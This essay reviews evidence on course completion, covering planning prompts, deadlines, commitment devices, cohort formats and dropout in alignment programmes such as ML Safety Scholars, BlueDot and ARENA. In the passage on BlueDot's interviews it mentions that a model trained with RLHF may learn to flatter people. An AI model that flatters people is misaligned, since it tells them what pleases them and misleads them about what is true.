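
*Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?* (Andor, Fels and colleagues, 2018) also found no overall effect on completion, in four randomised trials of a planning prompt in MOOCs outside Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 3% or a loss of more than 7%. In one course the prompt raised completion by 19%. That may reflect a real difference between courses, but even if the prompt had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance of a statistically significant result, in either direction, in at least one of four independent trials.

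*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* describes an earlier experiment in which Baker, Evans and Dee invited a random selection of the 18,043 participating learners to schedule when they would watch lectures. The invitation did not improve persistence. This is probably the nearest test of advising learners to put study time in their calendars, and the result is discouraging.

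University students hardly respond to this kind of help either. *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports on five years of testing online and text-message programmes with nearly 25,000 students at three campuses. Coaching slightly improved mental health and study time, but no programme significantly affected academic outcomes. The students studied five to eight hours a week less than they planned to, and the programmes did not change that.

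Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 trial on the same scale. The closest later work tests other methods or measures other outcomes. In *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) tested measures aimed at students, teachers and the school system among over 45,000 high-school students in Ecuador during the pandemic, and looked at study time and knowledge. Those students had support from teachers and schools, so the results are a poor guide to studying alone.

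Personalised reminders seem more promising than planning prompts. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* cites a 2023 study in which reminders raised clicks on course materials from 415 to 778 in one set of courses and from 304 to 446 in another. But clicks are an even earlier sign of engagement than the activity that faded in the MOOC trial, so the extra clicks may not have led to more finished courses.

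### A planning prompt for studying alignment alone

A solo learner has no opening survey, so they would have to put the questions to themselves. A version for alignment might ask:

- Which parts do you want to finish, and by when?
- When and where will you study in an ordinary week?
- What is most likely to get in the way, and what will you do when it does?
- What will you open first in your first session?

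A good answer might read: "I want to finish ARENA's two introductory sets, on transformers and interpretability, in ten weeks. I'll work in the library on Tuesdays and Thursdays from seven to nine, and on Sunday morning if I miss one of those. If I miss a whole week, I'll pick up at the exercise where I stopped. On the first Tuesday I'll open the transformers notebook and get the setup code to run."

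The spare Sunday is there in case the work takes longer than planned. *Better Plans, Better Outcomes* (2026), a paper on planning in a computing course, cites research showing that people consistently underestimate how long a task will take, even when they have done similar tasks before. It would be sensible to time the first few exercises before setting the finishing date. The spare session also keeps the plan from consisting only of times. That kind of plan was associated with dropping out in Yeomans and Reich's courses, although nobody has shown that changing the plan would change the outcome.

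One plan written at the start is unlikely to keep anyone studying for a year. If its effect lasts two weeks, it covers a third of a six-week reading course but only about 4% of a 48-week run through ARENA. Learners might do better if they wrote a new plan at each chapter boundary, where dropout rises. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* cites a finding that slightly supports this idea, that small daily commitments reduced procrastination in online courses. The 2020 trial tested activities at the start of a course, so it can't show whether repeating them helps.

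The expected gain from a single plan is small. The table treats each estimate as a relative change and applies it to the 15% completion rate among HarvardX and MITx learners who said they intended to finish.

| Estimate | Relative change | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeomans and Reich | +29% | 19.4% |
| Best of the four courses in Andor and colleagues | +19% | 17.9% |
| Upper limit of the overall estimate in Andor and colleagues | +3% | 15.5% |
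| One-tenth of the Yeomans and Reich effect | +2.9% | 15.4% |
| Lower limit of the overall estimate in Andor and colleagues | −7% | 14.0% |

The larger trials give little reason to expect a benefit greater than those in the third and fourth rows, which are four or five extra finishers for every thousand people who write a plan. A solo alignment learner may be more committed than the average person in these courses, and the result in the first row came from committed students. A larger benefit is therefore possible, but it would be a mistake to count on it.

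Writing the plan is still worth doing because it takes about ten minutes, which is little next to 384 hours of exercises. Naming a friend who will ask about progress also takes little effort, but like planning, it did not raise completion in the 2020 trial. The case for the value-writing exercise is weaker because it helped only in courses with a gap between countries, and nobody has measured whether self-paced alignment study has one.

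All of these estimates are for course completion. A plan could in principle also help someone learn more from the hours they study, but the MOOC trials were not designed to test that. In Oreopoulos and Petronijevic's experiments, even the coaching that got students to study longer did not change their academic results.

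## Self-paced university courses and experiments with deadlines

Learners face no penalty for ignoring a study plan, which may be one reason why planning prompts did so little for completion. University teachers and economists have tried stronger measures, including tests that students must pass before moving on, deadlines with penalties for lateness, and commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that penalize giving up. Companies that sell cohort courses claim that studying with other people on a shared timetable has the largest effect.

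### Keller's method

In *Good-bye, Teacher* (1968), the psychologist Fred Keller described teaching an introductory psychology course at Arizona State University in which students moved at their own speed. He divided the course into 30 units, each about the size of a homework assignment, and students had to master one before starting the next. For a reading unit, they received a textbook chapter and about 30 study questions, and came in for a test when they felt ready. The first test had ten fill-in questions and one short essay question. A proctor, an undergraduate who had done well in the course, marked it immediately with the student present.

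Students with more than four errors had to study again. Those with fewer could defend each doubtful answer, and the proctor accepted it if the explanation showed they understood the point. If the defence failed, they had to study for at least another 30 minutes before taking a new test. Even students with a perfect score usually had to explain an answer or two, partly to show they had done the work themselves. Failed tests did not count against anyone, and a student might take 40 or 50 tests in a semester. Lectures were optional rewards for students who had got far enough to follow them.

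The course still had some time constraints. Keller told students to cover two units a week if they wanted an A, and to withdraw if they hadn't passed a single test in the first two weeks. Nearly everyone took the final examination on the same day. In an earlier year, students could easily get a grade of Incomplete, which let them put off finishing the course. Keller then discouraged Incompletes and added testing hours, and he reports that students seemed to study more regularly afterwards.

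### Examination results and withdrawals

In one class of 208 students, A was the most common grade, and B, C and D were progressively rarer. The failures included 18 people who had given up without formally withdrawing. Keller also gave 66 of his students, mostly in their first year, an unannounced mid-term examination written by an instructor at an Ivy League college. They did better than the 161 students, mostly in their second year, who took it at that college.

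The mid-term is better evidence than Keller's own final, which mostly repeated questions from the unit tests, so students could have earned high marks by remembering the questions. The mid-term comparison was still imperfect, because Keller had to drop 13% of the questions to allow for differences in what the two courses covered.

Later studies also favoured his method. According to Athabasca University's *Personalized System of Instruction (PSI)*, a 1976 review by Taveggia found that students taught this way had the higher average examination score in all 28 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the odds of that would be about 1 in 268 million, the same as 28 coin tosses all landing heads. Chance therefore doesn't explain the result, but journals may have been less likely to publish unfavourable comparisons, and teachers who tried a new method may have been unusually keen.

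The evidence on completion is less encouraging. A 1979 meta-analysis by Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, which averaged the results of many studies, found higher examination scores under Keller's method but no clear effect on withdrawals. In 1990, Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns reviewed a wider range of courses that required mastery of each unit. They again found gains on examinations, but concluded that self-paced versions often lowered completion rates in college classes. Some of the gain could come from withdrawals, since students who leave don't sit the examination.

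A solo learner can easily copy the small units and the tests, and ARENA's exercises already provide both. ARENA's tests only check whether the code gives the right output, while a proctor would also ask why it works.

### The proofreading experiment

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports the best-known experiments on whether deadlines help. The first involved 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT who had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines in advance and lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. They had no practical reason to choose early dates, because the instructor gave no feedback until the end of the course. Yet only 27% of them chose the last day for all three papers.

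Students in the section with imposed deadlines earned higher grades, averaging 88.8 against 85.7 on the papers and 86 against 77 on a final project. However, Ariely and Wertenbroch assigned whole sections, not individual students, to the two conditions, so some other difference between the sections could explain the gap.

Their second experiment did randomise individuals. They hired 60 students to proofread three texts of computer-generated nonsense, each about ten pages long with 100 planted errors. The students earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had a deadline every week, another chose their own deadlines, and the third had a single deadline after three weeks.

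Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and were late by the fewest days. Those with a single deadline did worst, and those who chose their own dates were in between. Ten of the students who chose their own dates spaced them about evenly and did about as well as the weekly group. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate and try to prevent it, but don't choose the best dates for themselves.

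### The failed replication

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants. They found no significant effect of deadlines on the number of errors detected, lateness or pay. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, published the replication in July 2026.

Hyndman and Bisin preregistered their analysis and generated their texts with the same program. They reconstructed the instructions because neither original researcher could supply them. They also moved the work online and doubled the payments, but these changes applied to all three groups. An earlier run with 120 people in 2024 had given nearly the same results.

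People's estimates of how long they had worked also show how little of the original pattern survived:

| Deadlines | Minutes worked, original | Minutes worked, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84 | 226 |
| Chosen by the participant | 70 | 305 |
| One at the end | 51 | 188 |

The replication figures cover only people who submitted all three texts, and the differences between them are not statistically significant.

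Dropout also differed greatly between the two studies. The original article implies that everybody finished, but in the replication only about 50 of the 124 participants submitted all three texts, even though they could do so from home. People with weekly deadlines submitted the largest share of their texts, 52%, but chance could easily explain their lead.

Hyndman and Bisin also applied the original study's stated pay rule to its published averages for errors and lateness, and the result did not match the published earnings. By their calculation, many participants should have lost money. They had obtained the original data years earlier, but Ariely refused permission to publish their analysis of it.

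The replication is large enough to cast serious doubt on an effect as big as the one in 2002, but it could miss a smaller one. With about 41 people in each group, a difference between 40% and 60% in the share who submit a text would fall just short of statistical significance. The study is far too small to detect a deadline effect that raises completion from 15% to 20%.

### When deadlines lower completion

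Hyndman and Bisin summarise two other experiments in which deadlines made results worse. The one by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) is the closest to solo study, because its participants had to study. They earned $95 if they logged 75 hours in a particular location over five weeks, and nothing otherwise. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

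This may be because the risk of missing a target accumulates over the weeks. If missing one weekly target forfeits the payment, a student with a 90% chance of meeting each of the four has only a 66% chance of meeting them all (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A student who is ill in the second week would lose the payment even if they could make up the hours later.

In the other experiment, which Bisin and Hyndman published in 2020, people earned money for each task they finished and could not submit anything late. They tended to put off the work until just before the deadline, then found it harder than expected and ran out of time.

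A model that economists often use for procrastination can account for both the benefit and the harm. It assumes that people give full weight to what they feel now and multiply everything later by a number β between 0 and 1. Suppose a study session costs 10 units of effort and brings a benefit of 15 some time afterwards, and β is 0.6. The learner compares two options:

- Studying today is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1.
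- Studying tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3.

The learner therefore puts it off and sincerely intends to study tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the same calculation gives the same answer.

If a deadline adds a penalty of 7 for missing today's session, studying tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10 − 7) = −1.2. This is slightly worse than studying today, so the learner studies today.

But suppose the learner has a fever and studying today would take 20 units of effort. Waiting would be sensible, yet they would still incur the penalty. If the deadline is strict and late work doesn't count, they would also lose the whole benefit. How much a deadline helps therefore depends on how strongly someone procrastinates and how much their free time varies from week to week. It probably varies a lot for people who study alignment after work.

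For them, a soft target looks safer than a strict one. Someone who wants to finish an ARENA exercise set by the end of the month could set a date for each part but keep going after missing one. Soft targets had no reliable benefit in the proofreading experiments, but they are unlikely to cause the kind of failure that Burger and his colleagues found. Starting each part well before its date also makes sense, because people misjudge how hard a task will be.

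### A limit on distracting websites

Besides deadlines, which penalise lateness, learners can use commitment devices to restrict activities that compete with study. *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?* (Patterson, 2018) reports a randomised trial of three software tools. According to Patterson's working paper, the 657 participants were taking a MOOC hosted by Stanford University.

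The first tool was a commitment device that let students set in advance a daily limit on their time on distracting websites. The second gave a reminder after they had spent some time on such sites. The third let them block those sites whenever they went to the course website. A control group took the course as usual.

Students offered the first tool spent 24% more time on the course than the control group, earned grades 0.29 standard deviations higher, and were 40% more likely to finish. Patterson could not distinguish the results of the other two tools from the control group's.

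The 40% is a relative increase. Stephen Downes's post about the study, *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, gives the absolute gains as 11 percentage points in completion and 5.5 hours of study. These figures imply that about 27% of the control group and about 38% of the group with the commitment device finished, and that the control group spent about 23 hours on the course.

Patterson's randomised trial is one of the few to find a gain in completion, but it was small. If Patterson divided the students evenly, each group had about 164 people and the margin of error on the gain is about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. Trials of this size made planning prompts look much more effective than they later proved to be, and nobody seems to have repeated Patterson's trial on a larger scale.

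The higher grades don't show that students learned more from each hour. Courses normally give no marks for unsubmitted work, so a tool that keeps people in the course will raise the average grade even if it doesn't improve their understanding.

The tools may have had different effects because they acted at different times. The blocker started when a student opened the course, so it couldn't help someone who never opened it. The daily limit applied all evening, including the hours when the student would otherwise have put off studying. The reminder also acted during those hours, but students could ignore it.

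A solo learner can set such limits with free software. The result is weaker evidence on whether staking money helps, as with the deposit for the alignment programme TARA, because Patterson's tool limited distractions and did not fine anyone for dropping out.

### Weekly release

A course can also set a pace without any penalty by releasing one week's material at a time. *Staggered Versus All-At-Once Content Release in Massive Open Online Courses* (Mullaney and Reich, 2015) compared two runs of HeroesX, a HarvardX course on heroes in ancient Greek literature. HarvardX released the material weekly over four months in the first run, in 2013, and all at once in the second.

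Mullaney and Reich measured how closely students kept to the recommended syllabus. Students in the second run strayed further from it, but the two runs differed little in persistence or completion. Keeping everyone on the same week's material therefore seems to have mattered much less than the first run's designers assumed.

The comparison was not randomised, and the second, all-at-once run attracted different people. Some of those who most wanted the course had presumably taken it the first time. If they were also the most likely to finish, the second run did well with a less promising group. But people may have joined the second run because they liked its freedom.

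Letting students choose their release schedule makes the selection problem worse. *Factors affecting choice of access to content in a Learn Moodle MOOC* describes a course whose participants could see everything at once or unlock it week by week. Its author found hardly any earlier research on offering this choice. People who pick the weekly version may know they get overwhelmed, or may plan to finish the course, so comparing the two groups' completion rates would show little about the effect of the release schedule.

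Other evidence is less favourable to all-at-once release. In the courses that Lu, Bradlow and Hutchinson studied, users became less engaged after a switch to on-demand material. Summing up two years of work at HarvardX, Reich (2015) notes in *Practical Guidance from MOOC Research* that students value flexibility but benefit when they engage frequently. These findings are compatible with the HeroesX result. A student can study every Tuesday and Thursday whether or not the later weeks are already online, so the release schedule alone may not change how often students study.

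### The claim that 90% of cohort learners finish

Sellers of cohort courses often claim that 90% of their students finish, compared with 3% of people in self-paced courses. Both numbers can be accurate for particular courses, but they don't measure the effect of a cohort.

The 3% is close to the completion rate in Harvard and MIT's courses for 2017–18, when 3.1% of the people who opened a course finished it. That year, 46% of those who paid for a certificate finished. A company that compares its paying customers with everyone who opened a free course therefore starts with a roughly fifteenfold advantage from this difference alone. The full gap between 3% and 90% is thirtyfold, which leaves a factor of about two to explain.

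Selection can also produce much of that factor. Many cohort courses charge far more than $50, and some require an application. Even small signs of commitment predict completion. Evans, Baker and Dee (2015) found in *Persistence Patterns in Massive Open Online Courses* that students who filled in a survey before a course were more likely to finish it, although filling in a survey does not teach the material.

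Completion rates also depend on who is counted and what "finishing" means. Suppose 100 people pay for a course, 20 get a refund in the first fortnight and 72 finish. The completion rate is 72% of those who paid, but 90% if the company excludes the people who got refunds. "Finishing" might mean attending most of the calls, which is much easier than passing every assignment in a programming MOOC.

Comparing courses on a single platform removes some of these differences. In *What 27,156 Courses Tell Us About Cohort vs. Self-Paced Completion*, Crystal (2026) analysed courses on Ruzuku, a platform for selling online courses.

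| Format | Enrolments | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled: everyone follows the same calendar | 337,700 | 53.4% |
| On-demand: lessons appear at intervals after each person joins | 213,519 | 42.9% |
| Open-access: everything is available at once | 702,497 | 41.9% |

The completion rate for scheduled courses is 11.5 percentage points higher than for open-access courses. This makes it about 1.3 times as high, far less than a thirtyfold difference. The self-paced rate of 41.9% also shows that a 3% completion rate is not typical of all self-paced courses.

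The second and third rows differ by only one point, so on Ruzuku, releasing lessons gradually without a shared calendar is associated with almost no extra completion. This agrees with the HeroesX comparison. If the format of scheduled courses does cause their higher completion, the cause is more likely to be the shared dates or the presence of other people than the gradual release of lessons.

Selection could still explain scheduled courses' 11.5-point lead in completion rate. Teachers choose the format, so scheduled and open-access courses differ in subject, price and teaching. Students who sign up for fixed dates have probably checked that they are available then. In therapy and yoga, open-access courses have the higher completion rate, though Crystal sorted courses into subjects by keywords in their titles and some of those groups are small.

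Ruzuku's completion rates are also a poor guide to how many people would finish an alignment curriculum. The software can record a student as having completed a course without an exam, and a course can consist of one lesson. The figures leave out enrolments that were no longer active when Crystal took the data. They also count someone who had joined an open-access course the week before as not finishing, even if that person finished later.

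In the analysis, students who completed a lesson in their first week finished the course 78.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the rest. Keen students are probably more likely to do both, so the difference doesn't show that completing an early lesson makes people finish. Crystal calls it an association and points out that in a one-lesson course, completing the first lesson is the same as finishing the course.

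If a shared timetable did cause all of Ruzuku's gap, and had the same relative effect on people who intend to finish a MOOC, it would raise their completion rate from 15% to about 19%. That would still be a larger gain than the big trials found for planning prompts.

### What meeting in person adds

Goldberg and Ladd (2019), in *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support*, argue that online courses work best when students also meet in person. Goldberg taught a MOOC on entrepreneurship that drew nearly 37,000 people in its first two runs. About 37% of those who completed it had met local entrepreneurs for assignments, and 11% had teamed up with fellow students outside the course.

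Those percentages can't show that meeting people helps, because there are no matching figures for the students who dropped out. Meeting entrepreneurs was also part of the coursework, so students who did more of the course were more likely to have done it. Goldberg and Ladd report that people who finished were over a third more likely to start a company than enrollees who did not. But people who already planned to start one had more reason to finish.

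One student's account illustrates how studying with others might help. Yvette Mazariegos, a business owner in Belize, watched each video twice, first alone and then with other students at a screening organised by the US embassy at a local university. The screenings gave her a fixed time to study and let her discuss how the ideas applied to her business. They also doubled the time she spent on each video, which may have helped her learn even if she had watched alone both times.

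Keller's proctors gave more specific in-person support. They decided whether a student was ready to go on and found out why an answer was wrong. The comparisons of examination scores tested the whole method, including the small units and repeated tests, so they don't show how much the proctors contributed. Still, a proctor rarely had more than five or ten minutes for each student, and a solo learner could reasonably ask a friend who knows the material for that much time.

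## Dropout in two remote alignment courses

None of the experiments on deadlines involved people studying alignment. But two remote alignment programmes combined deadlines with expert help and other students, and their organisers counted how many people left. ML Safety Scholars, which paid its students, lost 39% of them. In BlueDot Impact's alignment course, about 30% of participants were absent by the eighth session, and between half and two-thirds did not hand in the final project.

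### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran this programme in summer 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Thomas Woodside, its project manager, reports that it admitted just over 100 of over 450 applicants. Participants spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning and three on the safety of deep learning systems, and could then do a project. The programme took ten weeks, one more than planned.

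The course materials were free online, so anybody could have studied them alone. The programme added deadlines, one required discussion a week, and teaching assistants who held 16 office hours a week, marked the assignments and followed up on missing work. It also paid students a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project, and withheld the final payment from those who dropped out.

Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%. Students at first had to pass every assignment, but Woodside later let them miss two, because about six of them would probably not have graduated in time otherwise. Under the original rules, the completion rate would have been about 55%.

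The graduates mostly did well on a final exam, so they seem to have learned the material. Woodside reports no test results for the people who dropped out.

The survey also left out dropouts. All 63 graduates answered it, because their last payment depended on it. Forty-four said the programme had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. Students who disliked the course or couldn't spare the time had mostly dropped out by then, so the survey captured little of their experience.

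### Why 41 students left

Woodside collected reasons from those who dropped out and broke them down by gender. The percentages appear to be shares of all the women and men who enrolled.

| Reason | Dropouts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | 20% | 9% |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 | 13% | 11% |
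| Had plagiarised | 8 | 17% | 5% |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| Work or school took up time | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Confused by what staff said about expectations | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 6 | 7% | 5% |

The counts add up to 56 because some students had more than one reason. They don't quite match the percentages. The count for people who found the content too hard or slow is 8, but the percentage implies about 12. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but competing demands on people's time clearly caused more of the dropout than difficulty did.

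Applicants to the programme had to tick a box confirming that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later told Woodside that they had thought this was an exaggeration. He suggests warning future applicants that earlier students made this mistake.

The students who doubted the figure were partly right. Only 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week, and 22% reported spending 20 hours or fewer. But the students who dropped out may have needed more time than those who graduated. A solo learner can't know whether a curriculum listed at 300 hours will take them more or less time than that until they have timed themselves on some of it.

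The deadlines also caused trouble because assignments were due a week after the week they belonged to, as in many university classes. Woodside had intended the extra week for finishing the work, but students put off starting, and many did not open the week five material until week six. He extended deadlines for everyone several times and cancelled one assignment. He now recommends frequent deadlines that fall as soon as the work should be done.

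He also regrets being strict about extensions at the start. Students who fell behind and asked for an extension nearly always got one, but others didn't ask. Some of those students plagiarised, and he suspects some dropped out because they assumed he would refuse. He would now give every student a few late days to use for any reason, which would make the deadlines more like soft targets.

The stipend helped people attend, but it also gave them a reason to cheat. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, at least two of whom seemed to have enrolled with no interest in the content. Forty-one people dropped out even though they stood to lose a payment. This is discouraging for a solo learner who hopes that staking $50 will be enough, although Woodside had no unpaid group for comparison.

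### Which students dropped out

Women were much more likely to drop out. About 30 women seem to have enrolled, judging by the percentages in the table, and 12 graduated, so roughly 60% dropped out, compared with about a third of men. In Woodside's analysis, which included other characteristics, the estimated odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high for women as for men, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12.

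The usual 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 18, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain. Women more often cited other commitments and personal or health reasons, and more of them had plagiarised. Woodside thinks he should have contacted students who were falling behind, especially women, and offered them extensions.

He found no significant relationship between dropping out and any of the following:

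- having taken an online machine-learning course;
- having studied multivariable calculus or advanced university mathematics;
- having completed an AI safety reading group;
- living in the United States;
- various features of the student's application.

Background may still matter. With only 104 students, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect, and all of them had passed a selection process that rejected more than three-quarters of applicants. Woodside writes that some students clearly lacked the programming experience they needed. But among people who meet the entry requirements, having the summer free probably does more to prevent dropout than taking another mathematics course.

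The order of the material also matters for anyone who might stop early. Safety came in week six, after five weeks of machine learning, so a student who left in week five had covered the prerequisites but hardly any of the technical safety material. Students who stayed spent about two weeks on safety instead of three, because the deep learning assignments took longer than planned. Woodside would cut the general machine-learning part and give the time to deep learning and safety.

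### BlueDot Impact's alignment course

BlueDot's course in 2024 was much less demanding, at about five hours a week. Participants read and did exercises on their own, then met in groups of five to eight with a facilitator. After a seven- or eight-week learning phase, they had four weeks to complete a project. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Course*, they received a certificate only after submitting a project, so formal completion required one.

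Adam Jones, who reviewed the courses for BlueDot, gives figures for several rounds in two 2024 articles, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* and *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*.

| Course | Attended last learning session | Attended last project session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 44% | not reported | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 35% | 25% |
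| Alignment, March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 39% | 36% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | not reported | 50% |

The first row is unreliable. BlueDot Impact says in *Who we are* that it was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023. For March 2024, Jones first gave 74% and later 71%, without explaining the change.

The largest drop in attendance in March, from 74% to 54%, came between the last learning session and the first project session. This looks like the dropout at chapter boundaries in MOOCs, but BlueDot had also split up the groups at that point. Participants had to meet new colleagues, often at a new time, and a facilitator told BlueDot that the bonds in the old groups would have kept people involved.

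In June, BlueDot kept the groups together. It also provided templates for the proposal and final write-up, showed examples of good projects, and had people set a goal each week. About half of those who finished the March learning phase submitted a project, compared with about three-quarters in June. The share of submissions that BlueDot rated as high-quality also rose, from 42% to 56%.

BlueDot made all these changes at once and with different participants, so nobody can tell which changes helped. A solo learner can use the free templates and examples, but keeping groups together doesn't apply to someone studying alone.

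Attendance is also an incomplete measure of what people did. Several participants in March skipped the project sessions because they preferred to talk to their facilitator alone or spend the time working. And someone could attend every session but do little of the reading.

In a group course, unlike in solo study, one person's dropout can also lead others to drop out. As people left, some groups became so small that BlueDot disbanded them and moved the remaining members to other groups. Some participants found this frustrating, and one was disappointed when their group shrank.

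### Accountability and the readings

Participants in both rounds said the meetings kept them going. In the March survey, half of the responses praised the group discussions, some for what people learned and some for the accountability. People valued the project sessions more for making them meet goals than for the feedback, which often came from participants working on other subjects. BlueDot sent this survey to everyone it had accepted, including dropouts, but Jones does not report how many of them replied.

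BlueDot Impact also interviewed participants in the June round. Most said learning in a group had motivated them to continue. Almost all did the required reading every week, and they often said this was because they felt committed to their group or to BlueDot's staff. One popular activity had each person research a topic and explain it to a partner, so anyone who came unprepared let their partner down.

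All the interviewees had completed the learning phase. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none answered. They may have felt just as accountable and left anyway, so the interviews can't show that accountability prevents dropout.

The interviewees' study habits varied. Some reserved time each week, and one had agreed with a manager to spend a working day on the course. Others read just before the meeting, or listened to the texts while exercising. Some went through the texts in order, while others started with whatever looked shortest or easiest. Since people with all these habits finished, the routine may matter less than having something to prepare for.

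Few participants did the optional reading. In March, it was rare for more than 20 of them to mark an optional text as read. A solo learner with a long reading list can reasonably treat the core texts as the whole course.

Most interviewees asked an LLM to explain difficult papers. It sometimes invented things, particularly if they hadn't given it the paper, and they found out only when they discussed the topic in the next session. Models have improved since 2024, but someone who studies alone still has no group discussion to reveal such errors. Several participants also found that having to explain an idea aloud exposed gaps in their understanding that they hadn't noticed.

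As a rough test of memory, BlueDot's interviews asked people to explain RLHF about eight weeks after the session on it. Most remembered the general idea and knew that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people. Few could describe the steps, in which a second model learns to predict the human ratings and then supplies the reward for training the first. Although these participants had done almost all the reading and discussed it, what most of them remembered was enough to follow a conversation about alignment but not to implement the method.

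One participant had studied an old version of the curriculum alone before taking the facilitated course, and regretted not starting with the course. This is the only direct comparison of the two formats in the interviews, and it comes from someone who had chosen to apply for the course.

### Current courses and missing figures

People now apply separately for the project, and BlueDot Impact gives priority to graduates of the course. Any completion rate for the current course would therefore exclude the stage where most people used to drop out, and would be higher than the 36% and 50% of 2024 even if participants behaved as before.

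In *Policies*, on its older course website, BlueDot Impact asks participants to attend every week and to join another group if they can't make their usual time. BlueDot may give a written warning to people who don't comply, and in very rare cases it removes them. It sets no minimum number of sessions and makes allowances for illness and emergencies, so the attendance rules probably explain little of the dropout.

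BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published completion rates for 2025 or 2026. It reports on its *About us* page that over 10,000 people have taken its courses, but this figure does not show how many finished. The closest recent figure comes from AI Safety Collab, which supports local groups running similar courses. When it advertised its 2025 round, it claimed a 63% completion rate for earlier rounds but did not define completion.

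There is no figure for self-paced study either. The only self-paced course on BlueDot Impact's list of main courses is an introduction for the general public. BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* describes it as a 90-minute course that anyone can start without applying, with a certificate at the end. Even if its completion rate were published, it would be weak evidence of how many people finish a technical curriculum that takes hundreds of hours.

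BlueDot Impact may have better data, because it asks people who run independent versions of its courses to report how many participants finished, and invites them to track their reading on its course site. Counting how many people started the technical readings there without a group, and how many of them ticked off the last one, would give the first direct estimate of solo completion.

### Slowing down instead of dropping out

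Between 39% and 64% of these students did not finish, even though organisers had selected them and given them experts to consult, and one programme had also paid them. The higher completion rate, 61%, is not necessarily a ceiling for solo learners, who have none of those advantages but also have no end date. A student who fell ill for three weeks could easily lose their place in either programme, whereas a solo learner can resume after recovering.

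Some of the stated reasons support this objection. Illness, family trouble and a busy period at work are often temporary, and people who found the content too slow to get through might have managed it at half the pace. Several dropouts from ML Safety Scholars asked for a track with a lower workload. More time would have been less help to the 12 who wanted to spend their time on something else.

A heavy workload doesn't seem to have been the main cause of dropout, because BlueDot's course and ML Safety Scholars lost people at similar weekly rates even though ML Safety Scholars took at least six times as many hours a week. ML Safety Scholars kept 61% of its students over ten weeks, which means it lost about 4.9% of those remaining each week. If everyone attended BlueDot's first session, the attendance at session eight implies a weekly loss of 4.8% in March and 5.6% in June.

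The two programmes differed in many other ways, including the stipend, and missing a session is not the same as dropping out. Even so, the comparison suggests that dropout depends partly on how many weeks a course lasts, and studying fewer hours a week makes it last longer. Ten weeks of ML Safety Scholars at 30 hours a week come to 300 hours. A solo learner studying eight hours a week would need more than 37 weeks, and at the same weekly dropout rate only 15% would finish. The true figure may be higher, since weekly dropout usually falls over time, or lower, since a solo learner has less support.

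Extra time can also be wasted. When Woodside's students had an additional week, they used it to start later, and self-paced versions of college courses often had lower completion rates. No study seems to have measured how many people return after pausing an alignment curriculum.

Counts from several rounds of two programmes show that people drop out even with support. The evidence that a slower pace would keep more of them enrolled is much weaker. That claim is inferred from the reasons that 41 people gave, and the similar weekly losses count against it.

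Cutting material has better support than stretching it out. When Woodside let students skip two assignments, about six more graduated. A solo learner could treat 60 hours of a 300-hour curriculum as the whole course, which would take seven and a half weeks at eight hours a week. If 4.9% of the remaining learners dropped out each week, just over two-thirds would finish.

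## The ARENA exercises with and without a group

ML Safety Scholars and BlueDot Impact each lost more than a third of their students, even though the students had deadlines and expert help. Two programmes that teach the ARENA exercises have lost almost no one. ARENA runs one of them, full-time in London. The other, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), began in Australia in 2025 for people who are also working or studying. ARENA asks its participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, and TARA asked its first participants how likely they would have been to finish it alone.

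### Who finishes in London

ARENA reports that 571 people applied for ARENA 8.0, the round that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and that 27 started and 26 finished. Nobody seems to have dropped out of the previous three rounds, since the number of people who arrived matches the number in the final survey for each: 28 in ARENA 5.0, 27 in ARENA 6.0 and 29 in ARENA 7.0. If so, 110 of the 111 people who started the four rounds finished.

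These figures leave out anyone who gave up their place before the first day. ARENA selected 35 people for the 2026 summer round, and eight of them could not come for personal reasons. Counting from selection, the completion rate is 26 out of 35, or 74%. The same report mentions 30 offers, which would make the rate 87%. Someone whose circumstances change during a course at home would have started it, and so would count as a dropout. In London, people have to set aside five weeks beforehand, so most of those who can't are never counted.

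The people who do come have few other demands on their time, and ARENA provides their housing and meals. They are also an unusual group. About one in twenty applicants started the summer round. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 8 had already done some work or research in AI safety.

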